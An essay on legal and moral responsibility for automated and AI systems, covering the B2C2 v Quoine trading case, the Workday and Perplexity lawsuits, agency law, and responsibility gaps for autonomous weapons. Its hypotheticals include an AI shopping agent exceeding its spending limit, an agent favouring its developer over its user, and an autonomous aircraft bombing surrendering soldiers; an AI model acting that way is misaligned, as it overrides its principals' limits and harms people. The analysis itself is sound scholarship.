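Either way, a court has to examine somebody's state of mind. It could examine what the printer buyers were thinking when they placed their orders, but nobody at B2C2 was thinking about ether at 11:52 p.m. The firm's only human traders were its two founders, who monitored trades between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Rules on electronic agents cover how two programs can make a contract, but not whose state of mind a court should examine.

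### The blender and the programmer

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Simon Thorley, the trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court, compared B2C2's trading program to a robot that assembles cars in place of a factory worker, and to a kitchen blender. He called all three "mere machines" that operate as people have programmed them to. A court that needed to know why a blender was run would ask the cook who switched it on. But someone who switches on a trading program may not know why it will offer ether at 10 bitcoins on a particular night. Thorley therefore looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

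B2C2's programmer was also a director of the firm, so the judge did not have to decide what would happen if B2C2 had bought its software from somebody else. A small trader who rents a program may not know about its fallback prices, and the programmer who chose them may have no part in the trade.

At trial, Boonen had to explain why he had set the fallback price at 10 bitcoins per ether. His original price was close to infinity, and a later version was about 50, before he settled on 10 in June 2016. Quoine suggested that he had lowered it so that exchanges would be less likely to reject the orders and he could profit from other people's errors. Boonen agreed that he had wanted exchanges to accept the orders, and that he had chosen a price B2C2 "would not regret". But he described it as a safeguard against bugs and volatile markets, for use "when the unfathomable actually crystallises". Thorley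 believed him and found his programming opportunistic but not sinister. He also accepted that Boonen had not thought in any detail about how such a trade might happen.

Four of the five appeal judges took the same approach. They called the program deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. For contracts made by such programs, they asked whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer. They also asked whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. They answered no to both questions. They added that knowledge acquired after the programming, up to the moment of the contract, also counts. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that the market was emptying and had left the program running to profit from it, Quoine would have had a much better case.

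The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised Thorley's approach. They argued that someone who does not know a contract is being made cannot know it contains a mistake, so anyone who traded by program would be immune. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. The majority replied that the programmer need only have a type of mistake in mind.

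This reply works for some programs. Suppose a programmer writes software that searches online shops for anything priced below 2% of its usual price and buys it immediately. She can know that such prices are nearly always typing errors without foreseeing the $66 printers, and she wrote the program to exploit those errors. A court could hold that knowledge against her, although she could argue that "nearly always" is not enough, since the majority spoke of offers that *only* a mistaken person would accept.

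The majority also doubted that the buyers had made the kind of mistake the common-law defence requires. The exchange's software was supposed to buy ether for them at the best available price, and it did. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges compared this to an old English case about a man who bought new oats, thinking they were old. If the age of the oats is not a term of the contract, he has to take them, even if the seller noticed his error and said nothing. On this reasoning, the common-law defence would fail whatever Boonen knew, but the judges left open whether equity might cover a wider range of mistakes.

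Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoins because their price had since risen so much, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth appeal judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He agreed that the common-law defence failed, but he thought equity could deal with a mistake this serious even if the mistake did not concern a term of the contract.

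He objected that his colleagues' test left out the most useful evidence, the market price at the time of the trades. If a seller quotes a price per pound when he means per piece, a court decides whether the buyer noticed the mistake by comparing the quoted price with the market price at the time. The majority looked mainly at what Boonen had thought ten months before the trades. On that test, Quoine could win only if Boonen had foreseen the specific breakdown, which was impossible, or had believed that no trade at 10 bitcoins could ever be genuine. Because Boonen could imagine some extraordinary market event that would justify the price, the trades stood, even though no such event had occurred.

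Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and he considered the answer obvious. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see at once that the price of ether had not really risen 250-fold.

The majority thought the email helped B2C2, if anyone. In their view, it showed only what Boonen believed after the trades, and a man who had set out to exploit such an error would not have reacted like that. This is a fair point about Boonen's honesty, but Mance treated the email as evidence of what Boonen would have realised at any time if he had been watching, and did not accuse him of planning to exploit an error.

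Thorley had called it "wholly artificial" to imagine people examining a trade that they had deliberately left to computers. Mance answered that courts in contract cases constantly consider what a reasonable person would have understood, and that people who use computers do not agree to accept whatever happens. He called computers "outworkers, not overlords". Quoine had been careless, but so have most people who make mistakes, and the same trades could have happened if a mouse had chewed through a cable. Quoine could have protected itself with a better contract, but so could many people who already get legal relief for their mistakes.

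He also thought it unconscionable for a trader to keep a windfall that the trader immediately recognised as the result of a major error. Under equity, a court could refuse to undo the trades if doing so would harm an innocent third party, such as someone who had bought the bitcoins from B2C2. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of them before Quoine cancelled the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent the cancellation.

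The majority's best argument is that traders need to know whether a completed trade will stand. The parties had agreed to trade without knowing when or at what price, and had not bargained for a chance to check the results. This is not very persuasive when the price is 250 times too high, because a trader who relies on keeping such a profit is relying on somebody else's disaster. But the same breakdown also led the exchange to buy ether that night at prices from 0.05 to 1 bitcoin. Someone might willingly have paid 0.05, but 1 bitcoin was 25 times the usual price. A court applying Mance's test would have to draw a line between those two prices.

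Mance's position is closer to the American rule on telegrams, which makes an exception for receivers who had reason to suspect an error. He would keep this exception even when no human reads the message. The majority's test removes most of it, because a programmer has little chance to suspect an error in an offer he never sees.

### A program that learned its prices

Both courts confined their reasoning to deterministic programs. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

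Suppose B2C2 had replaced Boonen's formula with a program trained on several years of trading records to make as much money as possible. The records include a dozen nights when few sellers were left in the market and traders who were forced to buy paid whatever those sellers asked. The program learns to raise its price to 10 bitcoins per ether when it has few competitors. On 19 April it sells 309.25 ether at this price to the same two customers.

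Its programmer knew the data she had used, the goal she had set, and her limits on order size. She could have known that markets sometimes run out of orders. But she never typed the number 10, and she may never have seen the program use it.

The majority would first ask whether she knew that only a mistaken buyer would accept the offer, but she did not know that there would be such an offer. Perhaps she ought to have known, if any careful programmer would have tested the program on an empty market, but she would also have had to work out why anyone would pay the price. She was trying to make money, like every other trader, and not to take advantage of a mistake. Nobody was watching at 11:52 p.m., so nobody learned of the problem in time.

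Thorley also concluded that Boonen did not know, but only after hearing him cross-examined about why he had chosen 10 and not 50. B2C2 might have lost if Boonen had been a less convincing witness. Nobody can be asked why the learned program chose its number, so a court will almost always find that nobody knew, even if the program had learned to recognise when other people's software was broken and charge them as much as possible. The programmer who wrote the 2% rule might have to give up her printers, while a rival whose program had learned to do the same thing from data could keep them.

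Singapore's courts treat someone who shuts his eyes to the obvious as having actual knowledge. This rule would apply to a programmer who cancelled a test because she suspected what it would reveal, but not to one who never thought of running the test, so a firm could benefit from a lack of curiosity.

The majority's reasoning depends on whether a person chose the program's responses, and knowing whether the program is deterministic doesn't settle that. If engineers freeze a program after training it, the same input always produces the same output, which meets the appeal judges' definition of "deterministic". But the judges also said that a deterministic program does just what it was programmed to do, without developing responses of its own, and that poorly describes a program whose responses came from data. Conversely, a program that picks a price of 9 or 10 bitcoins at random is not deterministic,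 yet its programmer knows everything relevant about its prices.

### Possible repairs

A court could adopt Mance's test. It gives the same result for the learned program as for Boonen's, because any reasonable trader would recognise a price of 10 bitcoins as an error. The test is harder to apply when the program picks up something that traders would not. For example, it might detect from tiny delays that a rival's software is malfunctioning and selling ether 2% too cheaply. A reasonable trader who saw only the price would think it a bargain, but one who also knew about the malfunction would see a mistake. The court would have to decide how much the reasonable trader is assumed to know. It should probably let the trade stand, since profiting from other people's small miscalculations is much of what traders do.

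Another approach is to look at the design choices of the firm that deployed the program. If its test records showed the program charging 10 bitcoins whenever the market emptied, and it used the program anyway, a court could find that it knew. If the firm had never tested for this, a court might say that it ought to have known. If it had tested thoroughly and the price had never appeared, the trades would stand. A court would also scrutinize Boonen's design more closely, because he had limited how much ether an order could sell but not how many bitcoins it could bring in.

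This would encourage firms to test their programs, but the buyers' loss would then depend on how diligent the seller had been, even though the price was equally absurd in every case. It would also require a change in the law. The judges in the printer case said that negligence alone was not enough for equity to intervene, because the parties to a contract do not owe each other a duty of care.

A court could instead attribute knowledge to the program and, through it, to the firm. Thorley quoted a British judge, Lord Briggs, who was confident that courts could identify the "governing mind" of robots as they already do for corporations. Quoine had argued that the law should treat trading programs as legal agents, the approach Seng and Tan reject. But without treating the software as a person, a court could count information in a firm's software as the firm's knowledge, like a letter in its filing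 cabinet.

On this view, even B2C2's original program contained damaging information. It valued an ether at $50 and a bitcoin at $1,200, so by its own figures it was selling $50 of ether for $12,000. Anyone who compared those amounts would have suspected a mistake. The program never compared them, because it checked only the value of the ether it was selling. If stored figures are enough, Quoine wins, and so will most people who make an obvious mistake in dealing with a program that has access to market prices. If the program must have something like a belief that the other side is mistaken, experts would have to look for one inside a learned program, and they might well disagree about whether they had found it.

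If a court counted stored figures as knowledge, it would still have to decide what a sensible person would conclude from them, which is Mance's question. His test is therefore the best of these repairs for contracts. The majority accepted that legislation might eventually be the better way to redesign the law in this area, but in 2020 they thought existing doctrine was adequate. Legislators could adopt Mance's test without deciding whether a program knows anything, because the test is meant to identify trades that should not stand. It would be much less suitable for crimes such as breaking into computers, where a court has to decide whether a particular person intended the act.

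## Software that acts for a client: Workday and Perplexity

B2C2 wrote and ran its own trading program, so nobody in that case had to ask whose program it was. Most people who use AI get it from a vendor that runs it for them on its own servers. If the software does something unlawful, the client can blame the vendor's software, and the vendor can say it merely supplied a tool. In two American lawsuits over this kind of software, the tool argument has so far failed for one vendor and succeeded for the other.

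### A hundred job applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that he was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m. He also applied to Hewlett Packard for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

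In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. American laws against discrimination by race, age and disability apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* explains that he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, and that he then added an argument that it was the employers' agent.

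The new argument succeeded in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Judge Rita Lin noted that the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Other courts had applied this to outside firms that took over one of an employer's traditional functions. One court held a retirement benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women, without considering whether the firm had done the calculations by machine. Lin thought that, if Mobley's allegations were true, the employers in his case had similarly given Workday the job of rejecting applicants or moving them on to an interview.

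Workday was reasonably worried about how far this reasoning would extend, since almost every employer uses another company's software to hire people. Lin answered that if an employer sorts applicants by birthday in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, neither the company that sells the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent. Neither program takes part in deciding whom to hire, whereas Workday's software allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others instead of applying the employer's criteria by rote.

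The spreadsheet excludes people over forty as effectively as an AI could, but the employer chose the criterion. If an employer sets its screening software to reject anyone with a two-year career gap, the software vendor is in much the same position as the spreadsheet company. But if the software learned from past hiring decisions to score such people lower, nobody at the employer chose this, and the vendor looks much more like a participant. In either case, the software may reject an applicant who spent two years recovering from an illness. Real products probably combine criteria that the customer sets with others that the software learned, so a court may have to find out which of them caused a particular rejection.

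In Lin's ruling, the legal agent is Workday, the company. The software is the means by which Workday does its job, as the mortality tables were for the benefits firm. Lin wrote at one point of delegating work to "an automated agent", but she did not make the software a legal agent. Her ruling therefore fits the tool classification and the *Restatement*'s rule that a program cannot be an agent. She rejected only Workday's further claim that a company that supplies a tool has no part in what the tool does.

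Her best argument was a hypothetical she put to Workday's lawyer, in which a vendor secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. If the statutes don't cover the vendor either, no one is liable for the vendor's deliberate discrimination.

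Mobley could not prove anything like this about Workday, and Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. He argued that Workday was aware of its software's effects, but being aware of a bad effect is not the same as intending it. His remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever anyone intended. This kind of claim suits software well because a court can begin by counting who got through the screening, whereas the Singapore judges had to reconstruct what a programmer had been thinking ten months before a trade.

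In June 2026, Lin refused most of Workday's latest request to dismiss the case. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she rejected a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, but kept one about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which could count against people with disabilities. She also let applicants from outside California sue under California law. Workday had objected that this made no sense for a Texan applying to a Texas employer for work in Texas. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that the applicants had alleged that Workday trained and operated the software at its California headquarters, and that the scoring and rejections therefore came from there.

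Lin treated the rejections as something Workday may have been doing itself, in California. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software is only the employer's tool. If someone in Texas hits a person there with a hammer made in California, Texas law applies because the blow happened in Texas.

The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, and told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control. Evidence about how the software was used could settle the factual part of that claim. The defence would be much stronger if the employers' staff read the applications and often disagreed with the software than if they approved whatever it recommended. Mobley received a rejection at 1:50 in the morning, which suggests that nobody had read his application.

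### Who visited Amazon?

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an AI agent called the Assistant. If a customer asks it to buy printer paper on Amazon, the Assistant can go into the customer's account, compare products and place the order. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, broke Amazon's terms of service and created security risks, and that Perplexity had ignored repeated requests to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep AI agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

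Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids unauthorized access to computers, and on a similar California law. Amazon's customers had asked the Assistant to use their accounts, and the dispute was over whether their permission was enough to authorize its access.

The argument for Perplexity is that the Assistant is the customer's tool, like any other browser. Ordinary browsers already fetch pages, remember passwords and fill in addresses, and nobody considers the browser's maker to be the shopper. A blind customer may use a program that reads the page aloud and helps operate the buttons. The Assistant does more of the work, but the customer still decides to shop and says what to buy. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argued that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers.

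The argument for Amazon is that the Assistant is a separate visitor. A wholesale club that lets members bring a shopping list and a calculator can still turn away a professional shopper using a member's card, even if the member agreed to lend it. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had taken this approach in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures had used Facebook with its users' consent, and the court held that their consent was no longer enough once Facebook told the company to stop.

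On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that decision to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon until the case ended. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had previously applied the Power Ventures approach to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and overturned it on 4 August.

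The three appeal judges began with how the Assistant works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, such as which button to press, and the customer's computer carries them out. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Power Ventures, by contrast, had caused messages to go out on Facebook from its own systems.

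The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. They also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using AI agents, and courts are supposed to read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

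If the Assistant is a tool, it cannot be the intruder. But Amazon was suing Perplexity, and the tool could have belonged to Perplexity, the customer, or both. The judges treated it as the customer's because of the route the data took.

Suppose a woman owns a small robot and asks a company to use it to buy her groceries. The company's staff watch through the robot's camera and steer it around the supermarket by radio. By the judges' reasoning, the woman has visited the supermarket and the company has not. If the company sends its own robot instead, the company has probably visited, even though the robot does the same things in the store. Similarly, an AI company could run the browser on its own servers instead of the customer's computer, so that its servers contact the website directly. The judges accepted that such direct communication, or greater control by the company, might change the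 result.

The decision is consistent with Lin's, probably because it concerns a statute about entering computers. It is less odd for such a statute to depend on where a browser runs than it would be for a general theory of responsibility. Perplexity's servers choose which button to press, much as Workday's software chooses whom to reject, so Perplexity would look like a participant if the legal question were who took part in the choice. But the discrimination statutes expressly mention agents, and courts read them broadly to protect people, whereas under the hacking statute it doesn't matter who helped choose a purchase.

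The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman comments that if Perplexity is not responsible for the visit, Amazon may have claims against the customers who asked for it. Most of them will never have checked whether Amazon allows AI agents. The tool classification makes the customer the one who accessed the site, though Amazon seems unlikely to sue someone over a routine purchase.

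Goldman also recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. As he understood the facts, the brokers operated the software themselves. Amazon might therefore still win against Perplexity on another legal theory.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the decision in place on 10 September. These rulings concerned only the temporary order, and the lawsuit went back to the trial court.

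### What a legal agent can do, and what it owes

Neither case settles what happens between a user and a shop when the user's AI agent buys the wrong thing. Agency law has dealt with such disputes for centuries, but only where the agent was a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the *Restatement*'s definition of agency, under which the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so.

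Suppose an office sends Tom to buy its stationery. His *actual authority* covers whatever the office has told him to do and whatever reasonably goes with it, such as paying for delivery. He may also have *apparent authority*, which depends on what the office has led other people to believe. If the office fires Tom without telling the stationer, and he places his usual order the next day, the office may have to pay for it.

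Tom also owes the office loyalty. He can't secretly take a commission from the stationer, or buy from his brother at twice the price. If he goes beyond his authority, he may have to compensate the office for disobeying it, or the stationer for claiming an authority he didn't have. The office has to honour the contracts he makes within his actual or apparent authority. If he is an employee, the office is also vicariously liable for his carelessness.

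The fullest argument for extending these rules to software is *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White. They argued that a court could treat a program as its operator's agent in making contracts without first declaring it a legal person. The operator's instructions would define the program's actual authority, and other people could rely on its apparent authority. Chopra and White thought this would be fairer to operators than the tool rule, which holds them to almost anything their programs do. They also proposed attributing a program's knowledge to its operator, which might have changed the result for B2C2.

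Kolt is more interested in using agency law to understand AI agents than in giving them a legal status. His example is a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent can use, when it has to ask permission, what it must report, and whether it can hire other agents, human or artificial. A sensible human employee would fill in many of these gaps by guessing what the employer would want. Agency law has rules for judging such guesses, but the tool classification offers little help with them because tools aren't expected to guess what their users want.

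### An agent that spends $900 instead of $500

Ana wants a bicycle and tells her AI agent to spend up to $500. The agent orders one for $900 from a shop that will build it to her measurements. Nobody else would pay more than $650 for it, so whoever ends up with it will be $250 worse off.

Under the tool rule, Ana placed the order herself through her software, and she owes $900. Her main defense is mistake, which could help her if the shop knew something had gone wrong. Under the agency rule, the agent had no actual authority to spend $900, so the result depends on whether it had apparent authority.

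| What the shop knew | Tool rule | Agency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana had told the shop that the agent would order for her, but hadn't mentioned a limit | Ana pays | Ana pays |
| The order stated Ana's $500 limit | Ana probably doesn't pay, because the shop knew of the mistake | Ana doesn't pay |
| The shop had never heard from Ana, and the agent said it was ordering for her | Ana pays | Ana doesn't pay |

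The rules give different results only when the shop had never heard from Ana. An agent cannot give itself apparent authority by claiming to have it, since otherwise any stranger could spend Ana's money by using her name. The shop could have checked with Ana before cutting the tubes. But if she rides the bicycle to work for a month, she has accepted the purchase and has to pay for it.

Perplexity's Assistant works in the customer's own account, so a shop may not know that an agent is involved. If the shop thinks it is dealing with Ana herself, apparent authority doesn't quite fit, because the shop isn't relying on anyone's authority to act for her. A court would probably make her pay anyway, because she let the agent use her account. But the shop never had a reason to ask about a limit. Amazon's complaint that the Assistant did not identify itself would therefore matter more under agency law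 than under the tool rule, which treats the order as Ana's whether or not she typed it.

### An agent that cannot pay

If Ana's agent were a man named Ben and she had to pay the $250, she could sue him for disobeying her. If she didn't have to pay, the shop could sue him for claiming an authority he lacked. Software has no money, so whoever first bears the loss is left with it. Agency law can be generous to principals partly because there is normally a second person to sue.

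Ben would also be more careful next time, having lost $250 and perhaps a client. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, which are usually used to control human agents, will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Some scholars would place legal duties on AI systems themselves, but such duties have little effect on a system that loses nothing by breaking them.

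Desai and Riedl (2026) see this as a reason not to apply agency law to software directly. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they instead treat the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. One of their methods uses APIs, the interfaces through which one program makes requests to another. For example, Ana's payment service could refuse any request from her agent for more than $500. This would work better than suing Ben, because the shop would never have received the order.

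A spending limit stops only the mistakes that someone anticipated. Desai and Riedl mention a journalist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, which a $500 limit would have allowed. Ana's agent could also spend its full $500 on a bicycle with bad brakes. To prevent that, the developer has to build judgement about what she wants into the software.

### Whose side is the agent on?

The developer's interests may differ from Ana's. Suppose the bicycle shop pays the developer a 10% commission on every sale. The developer earns $50 if the agent spends $500 and $90 if it spends $900, so the mistake earns it an extra $40 and it has less reason to fix it. If Ben had secretly taken this commission, he would have owed it to Ana. The software received no commission, because the shop paid the developer. Under Chopra and White's proposal, the program would be Ana's agent, and the developer could keep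 the commission unless some other rule forbade it.

Amazon raised a version of this worry in court when it claimed, as evidence of harm to itself, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer. The judges thought this weak and abstract, and Amazon is not a neutral adviser on what its customers should buy. But an agent that seems to be working for a customer could mislead her more easily than Amazon could, because she can see that Amazon is the seller.

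Desai and Riedl find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and they propose adding it to the training that developers use to make models behave as people intend. This could help when an agent favours the wrong party by accident, but it is less promising when the developer profits from the favouritism, because the developer also does the training.

A more direct solution would be to treat the developer as Ana's legal agent, as Lin treated Workday. The developer can pay damages, and the risk of paying them would give it a reason to respect the $500 limit. Ana could claim her $250 without proving that the software's design was defective, and she could also claim the commission.

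An agent in the usual sense, however, must accept the role and work under the principal's control. Developers will say in their terms that they only supply software, though courts can look past such labels. Control is a more serious problem, because Ana can tell the software what to buy but has no say in how the developer trains it. Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control over Workday as a reason for making it liable. That makes sense under statutes meant to stop discrimination, but it is an awkward basis for an ordinary agency relationship.

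A company like Perplexity would also have a reason to resist taking on a duty to its customers. It won its appeal because the judges thought that the customer, not the company, had visited Amazon. If Perplexity were the customer's personal shopper, with a duty to find her the best price, Amazon could much more easily argue that the company had visited too.

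## The autonomous weapon: who can be blamed

A court can make someone pay for Ana's $900 bicycle without finding anyone at fault. Compensation is not enough for a war crime, because people also expect the guilty person to stand trial. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argued that sufficiently autonomous weapons would commit crimes for which no court could fairly try anyone, and that armies should therefore not use them.

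### The soldiers who surrendered

Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not mistaken them for anyone else, and nobody gave it confused orders. It has reasons, though not good ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps it meant to frighten other soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did the same thing would face a war crimes charge.

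He thinks someone must be answerable for deaths in war, because an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. The dead soldiers' families are also entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason, since nobody decides who will step on one. Johnson used a landmine to make nearly the opposite point, that the intentions of the people who designed and buried it still explain the child's death.

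The aircraft's programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But if they warned the air force that the aircraft might sometimes attack the wrong people, and the air force bought it anyway, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. He adds that a weapon that learns from experience may make choices its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

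The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she is responsible if they do. Sparrow agrees that this comparison may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But unlike a stray shell, the aircraft in his example chose its target. The officer's orders influenced that choice without determining it, so he thinks punishing her for deaths she did not control would be unfair.

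The last candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. In Sparrow's view, the air force could not punish it by docking any wages it earned, locking it in a hangar or sending electric shocks through its damage sensors unless the aircraft suffered. The suffering would have to be real enough that people would feel sorry for the aircraft, and would feel they had seriously wronged it if they learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A machine like that would be a person. Losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a human soldier, so there would be little point in sending a machine instead.

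An obvious precaution is to have a human approve every attack. When Sparrow asked the manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army project to build a "robot army", the manager quickly insisted that a human would. Sparrow expects the rule to erode, because battles are getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link between a weapon and its supervisor. Approval may also be a weak safeguard, since a fighter pilot whose computer marks an approaching aircraft as hostile may have seconds to decide and no independent way to check. If the computer is wrong, she risks becoming a moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's error.

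### Child soldiers and their commanders

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to treat a weapon as independent enough to excuse its commander but not to take the blame, because anything that makes genuine decisions must be morally responsible for them. It concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

Sparrow's example of the child soldier shows that someone can make decisions without being responsible for them. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides whom to shoot, and nobody fully controls him, but he doesn't understand what he is doing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

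The comparison with child soldiers helps Sparrow less when we consider the adults who use them. Most people would regard an officer who arms ten-year-olds as one of the worst criminals in the war, and her lack of control over them makes her crime worse. Sparrow could reply that she is guilty of using child soldiers but not of the particular murders they commit. The distinction is real, since a court could convict her of recruiting children even if they never fired a shot. But by the same distinction, somebody can be guilty of sending an autonomous weapon even if nobody is guilty of the particular killings it carries out.

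His premise that nobody else can be responsible for an agent's autonomous acts is also too strong. Adult soldiers are autonomous in every sense that matters here, yet international law holds commanders responsible for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and could have prevented. The commander's responsibility adds to the soldiers' guilt without reducing it. The officer who sent the aircraft can therefore escape blame only if she had no good reason to expect the bombing or no way to prevent it.

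### Matthias on control

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had reached a similar conclusion three years earlier, mostly about machines that nobody would think of as killers. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
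2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The maker decides how it works, and the operating manual passes control to the user by explaining what it will do.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour in response to surroundings its maker never saw, so nobody can write a manual that describes what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information than its operator, or works where no expert is available.
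5. Such machines will therefore cause some harm for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias adds that most people are unwilling to give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs. Society therefore has to find a way to deal with the gap.

His example for the second premise is a candle. Someone who burns down his house with one is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The same rule applies to a spear or an automobile. If the third premise is right, the rule does not simply extend to a learning machine.

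Software that runs the elevators in a tall office building and learns from the traffic might learn during a week-long conference to keep empty elevators waiting on the 34th floor, then have to unlearn this when the conference ends. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are inevitable. Matthias imagines one that leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually approach the best average waiting time, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

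Many AI systems do not learn while in use, because their developers stop changing them after training. Matthias points out that even after training, nobody can tell what a neural network has learned, or failed to learn, by inspecting it. People can only try different inputs and observe the outputs. The third premise could therefore refer to "a machine whose behaviour comes from training" without weakening the argument much.

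The first premise is the doubtful one, because Matthias sets such a high standard for control. He considers the reply that a manufacturer might at least know that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but dismisses it in a footnote because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But a manufacturer of car brakes doesn't know which set will fail either. It knows roughly how many will, and is responsible for deciding whether that number is low enough. If control required more than this, nobody would control ordinary machines, and the responsibility gap would apply to them too.

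In another footnote, he concedes that the elevator company might be responsible for *selling* such elevators if it did not properly warn its customers. He calls this "a different point", but it is arguably the most important one.

### Blame for the decision to send it

Suppose the air force has tested its pilotless aircraft and found that it wrongly attacks surrendering soldiers in one of every 1,000 encounters with them. A commander who expects about 1,000 such encounters during a campaign can expect about one wrongful attack, though she cannot predict when it will happen.

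If human pilots would commit a massacre only once in 100,000 encounters, she has chosen to make massacres 100 times more likely. Pleading that the aircraft picked its own targets would be absurd, because she knew the risk and could have sent pilots. If she never asked for the test results, she is no less to blame, because a careful officer would have asked.

This reply challenges the first premise of Matthias's argument. Someone who controls the risk can be to blame for an individual event they did not control. The reply also supports Johnson's view that whoever releases a worm that learns is to blame for what it does.

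Now suppose that human pilots are worse and would commit five massacres in 1,000 encounters. The commander sends the aircraft for that reason. It performs as the tests predicted and kills one column of surrendering soldiers. The commander has done nothing wrong, the programmers were careful, and the aircraft cannot be blamed. As with the hospital's missed heart attack, anyone blamed for the deaths would be a scapegoat.

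It is less clear that this counts against the weapon. Human pilots would have committed five massacres, and five trials would have followed if the authorities had prosecuted them properly. Soldiers considering surrender would presumably rather face the machine. Sparrow could answer that respect for the enemy matters as well as the number of dead, and he later based an argument against autonomous weapons on respect. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that autonomous weapons are not really different in this respect from weapons that armies already use. A bomb dropped from 30,000 feet, for example, also expresses no particular regard for the people below.

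### Responsibility without a culprit

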